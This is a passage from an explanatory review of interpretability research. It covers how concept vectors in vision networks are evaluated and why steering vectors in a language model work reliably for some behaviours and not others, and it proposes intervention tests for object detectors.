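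| Training data for the concept vectors | Cosine with reference | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Images that look very different | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
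| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Researchers use the vision models CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO to label concepts automatically. The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, including the last, where the fixed rule did little better than guessing (0.03). Class accuracy therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the scores represent their concepts.

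Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Training with Grounding DINO's labels led to 85% concept accuracy, even though Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any image. A vector that rarely detects anything can therefore still be right most of the time.

The cosine alone is no more reliable. Training with random label noise produced vectors almost perpendicular to the reference vectors, yet they identified the concepts with 98% accuracy. As in ResNet-50, very different directions can separate the same images. Conversely, the vectors in the second row had a cosine of 0.97 with the reference vectors but only 70% concept accuracy. A badly placed threshold would explain this, since the fixed rule still worked.

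"Faithful" in this work means that the scores predict the true concept labels. Even perfect scores leave open whether the network uses the concepts. When the concept vectors were trained on the task images, the final classifier still used information in the scores beyond the concepts themselves. It is also a new classifier, so its behaviour cannot show how the original network made its predictions.

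Accuracy is useful evidence only when compared with the accuracy from the same number of random scores, much as a probe's accuracy needs a control task. Even if the concept scores did clearly better than random ones, that would show only that the concepts help predict the class, not that the original network relies on them.

### Adding one vector to a language model

Adding a concept vector to the activations tests the original network directly. Researchers do this to change how language models answer, and call the added vector a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates why the method works for some behaviours and not others.

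The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one behaviour. In one question, the options are 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and choosing the 10 dollars shows a preference for immediate rewards.

For each of 250 training questions, Braun ran the model once with each answer filled in and recorded the activations at layer 13. If aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour and aᵢ⁻ the activation for the other answer, the steering vector is the average difference

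s = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

The vector s is the same as the difference of averages that FastCAV uses, except possibly in length. Braun added s to the same layer while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour changed.

The average effect across the 36 behaviours was in the intended direction, but about a third of the answers shifted the other way. This share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours.

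An average effect can hide such failures. Suppose three questions have an activation difference of (1, 0) and a fourth has (−1, 1). The steering vector is the mean of these differences, (0.5, 0.25). If each answer changes by the dot product of the steering vector and its own difference, steering changes the first three by 0.5 and the fourth by −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The average effect is positive, although the fourth answer moves the wrong way.

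### Agreement and separation

Steering had larger effects and shifted fewer answers the wrong way for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector.

When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which shortens the steering vector. The individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest. A typical difference was therefore around 60 degrees from the steering vector even for the easiest behaviours.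 The differences still shared a direction, because 500 random vectors of equal length would each be about 22 times as long as their average.

The second predictor was how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this by dividing the distance between the two averages by the activations' typical spread. If the averages are at −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a separation of 4, and a standard deviation of 2 gives a separation of 1. Behaviours with greater separation were also easier to steer.

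These results come from one model and one layer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that separation correlates with the effect of steering across several model families and after controlling for major confounders.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single constant shift poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, and suggests that such behaviours may have nonlinear representations. But low agreement could also mean that a behaviour has several variants, each with its own direction, in which case a few separate vectors might work well. If the directions varied continuously, the shift would have to depend on the activation. Clustering the differences for each behaviour could help distinguish these cases.

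Linear classifiers completely separated the two sets of activations, even for an example behaviour that was hard to steer. But Braun plotted the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers, which is too few for a real test in 4,096 dimensions. The result needs checking on new questions before it can support the claim that a model can represent a behaviour linearly and still resist steering.

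Braun describes the findings as correlational. In another experiment in the thesis, adding instructions or examples to the training prompts made the individual differences agree more but did not make steering clearly more reliable. The added text may create a shared direction, because every question for a behaviour gets the same kind of instruction. Agreement therefore seems to predict which behaviours are easy to steer but not to be enough to make them easy to steer. However, the test questions had no added text, which may have favoured vectors from the plain prompts.

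The seven types of prompt also produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with average cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. But the vectors had similar effects on average, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer with all of them. So a vector that changes the output may not be the only direction that affects that behaviour.

### An analogy with local vectors

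Activation differences in a language model vary across examples, much as LoCEs do in a vision network. Each example produces one vector, and averaging these vectors gives the steering vector in the language model and the GloCE in the vision network. Either average can represent the individual vectors badly.

This is only an analogy, because Braun's vectors are differences between activations, whereas LoCEs are classifier weights that depend heavily on the background. Braun also measured the effect on the model's answers, and the LoCE experiments include no comparable measurement. Low agreement among the LoCEs for "car" would therefore not show that adding a car vector has an unreliable effect on a detector. Low agreement might help predict where the GloCE segments badly. Comparing the average cosine between LoCEs and their GloCE with the GloCE's IoU in each layer would test this.

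### A missing test for segmentation

Mikriukov and colleagues measured how well LoCEs reproduce masks and which LoCEs lie close together. They did not measure how the vectors affect a network's output, so their results cannot show whether a detector uses its separate groups of near and distant cars.

An intervention could test this. The first step would be to find the direction in which the activations move when a distant car appears, for example by pasting the same car into many scenes. The second would be to remove this direction from the deep layer of DETR or YOLOv5 and count how many cars the network misses at each distance. An SGloCE would be a poor substitute for this direction, because a vector that detects a concept well often differs from the direction in which the activations move when the concept appears.

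If the detector missed many more distant cars but about as many near ones as before, that would be good evidence that it uses a separate direction for distant cars. Small boats would again be a useful control for size. If detection got equally worse for near and distant cars, all cars would probably share the direction. If nothing changed, the detector might not use the direction at all, or it might still recognise distant cars from information elsewhere in the layer.

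A similar experiment could test whether overlap between concepts affects the detector's output. One could move the activations of trucks towards those of buses and record when the detector changes its label. If trucks in mixed clusters changed label after a much smaller shift than other trucks, the overlap would affect the output and not just be a feature of the fitted vectors.
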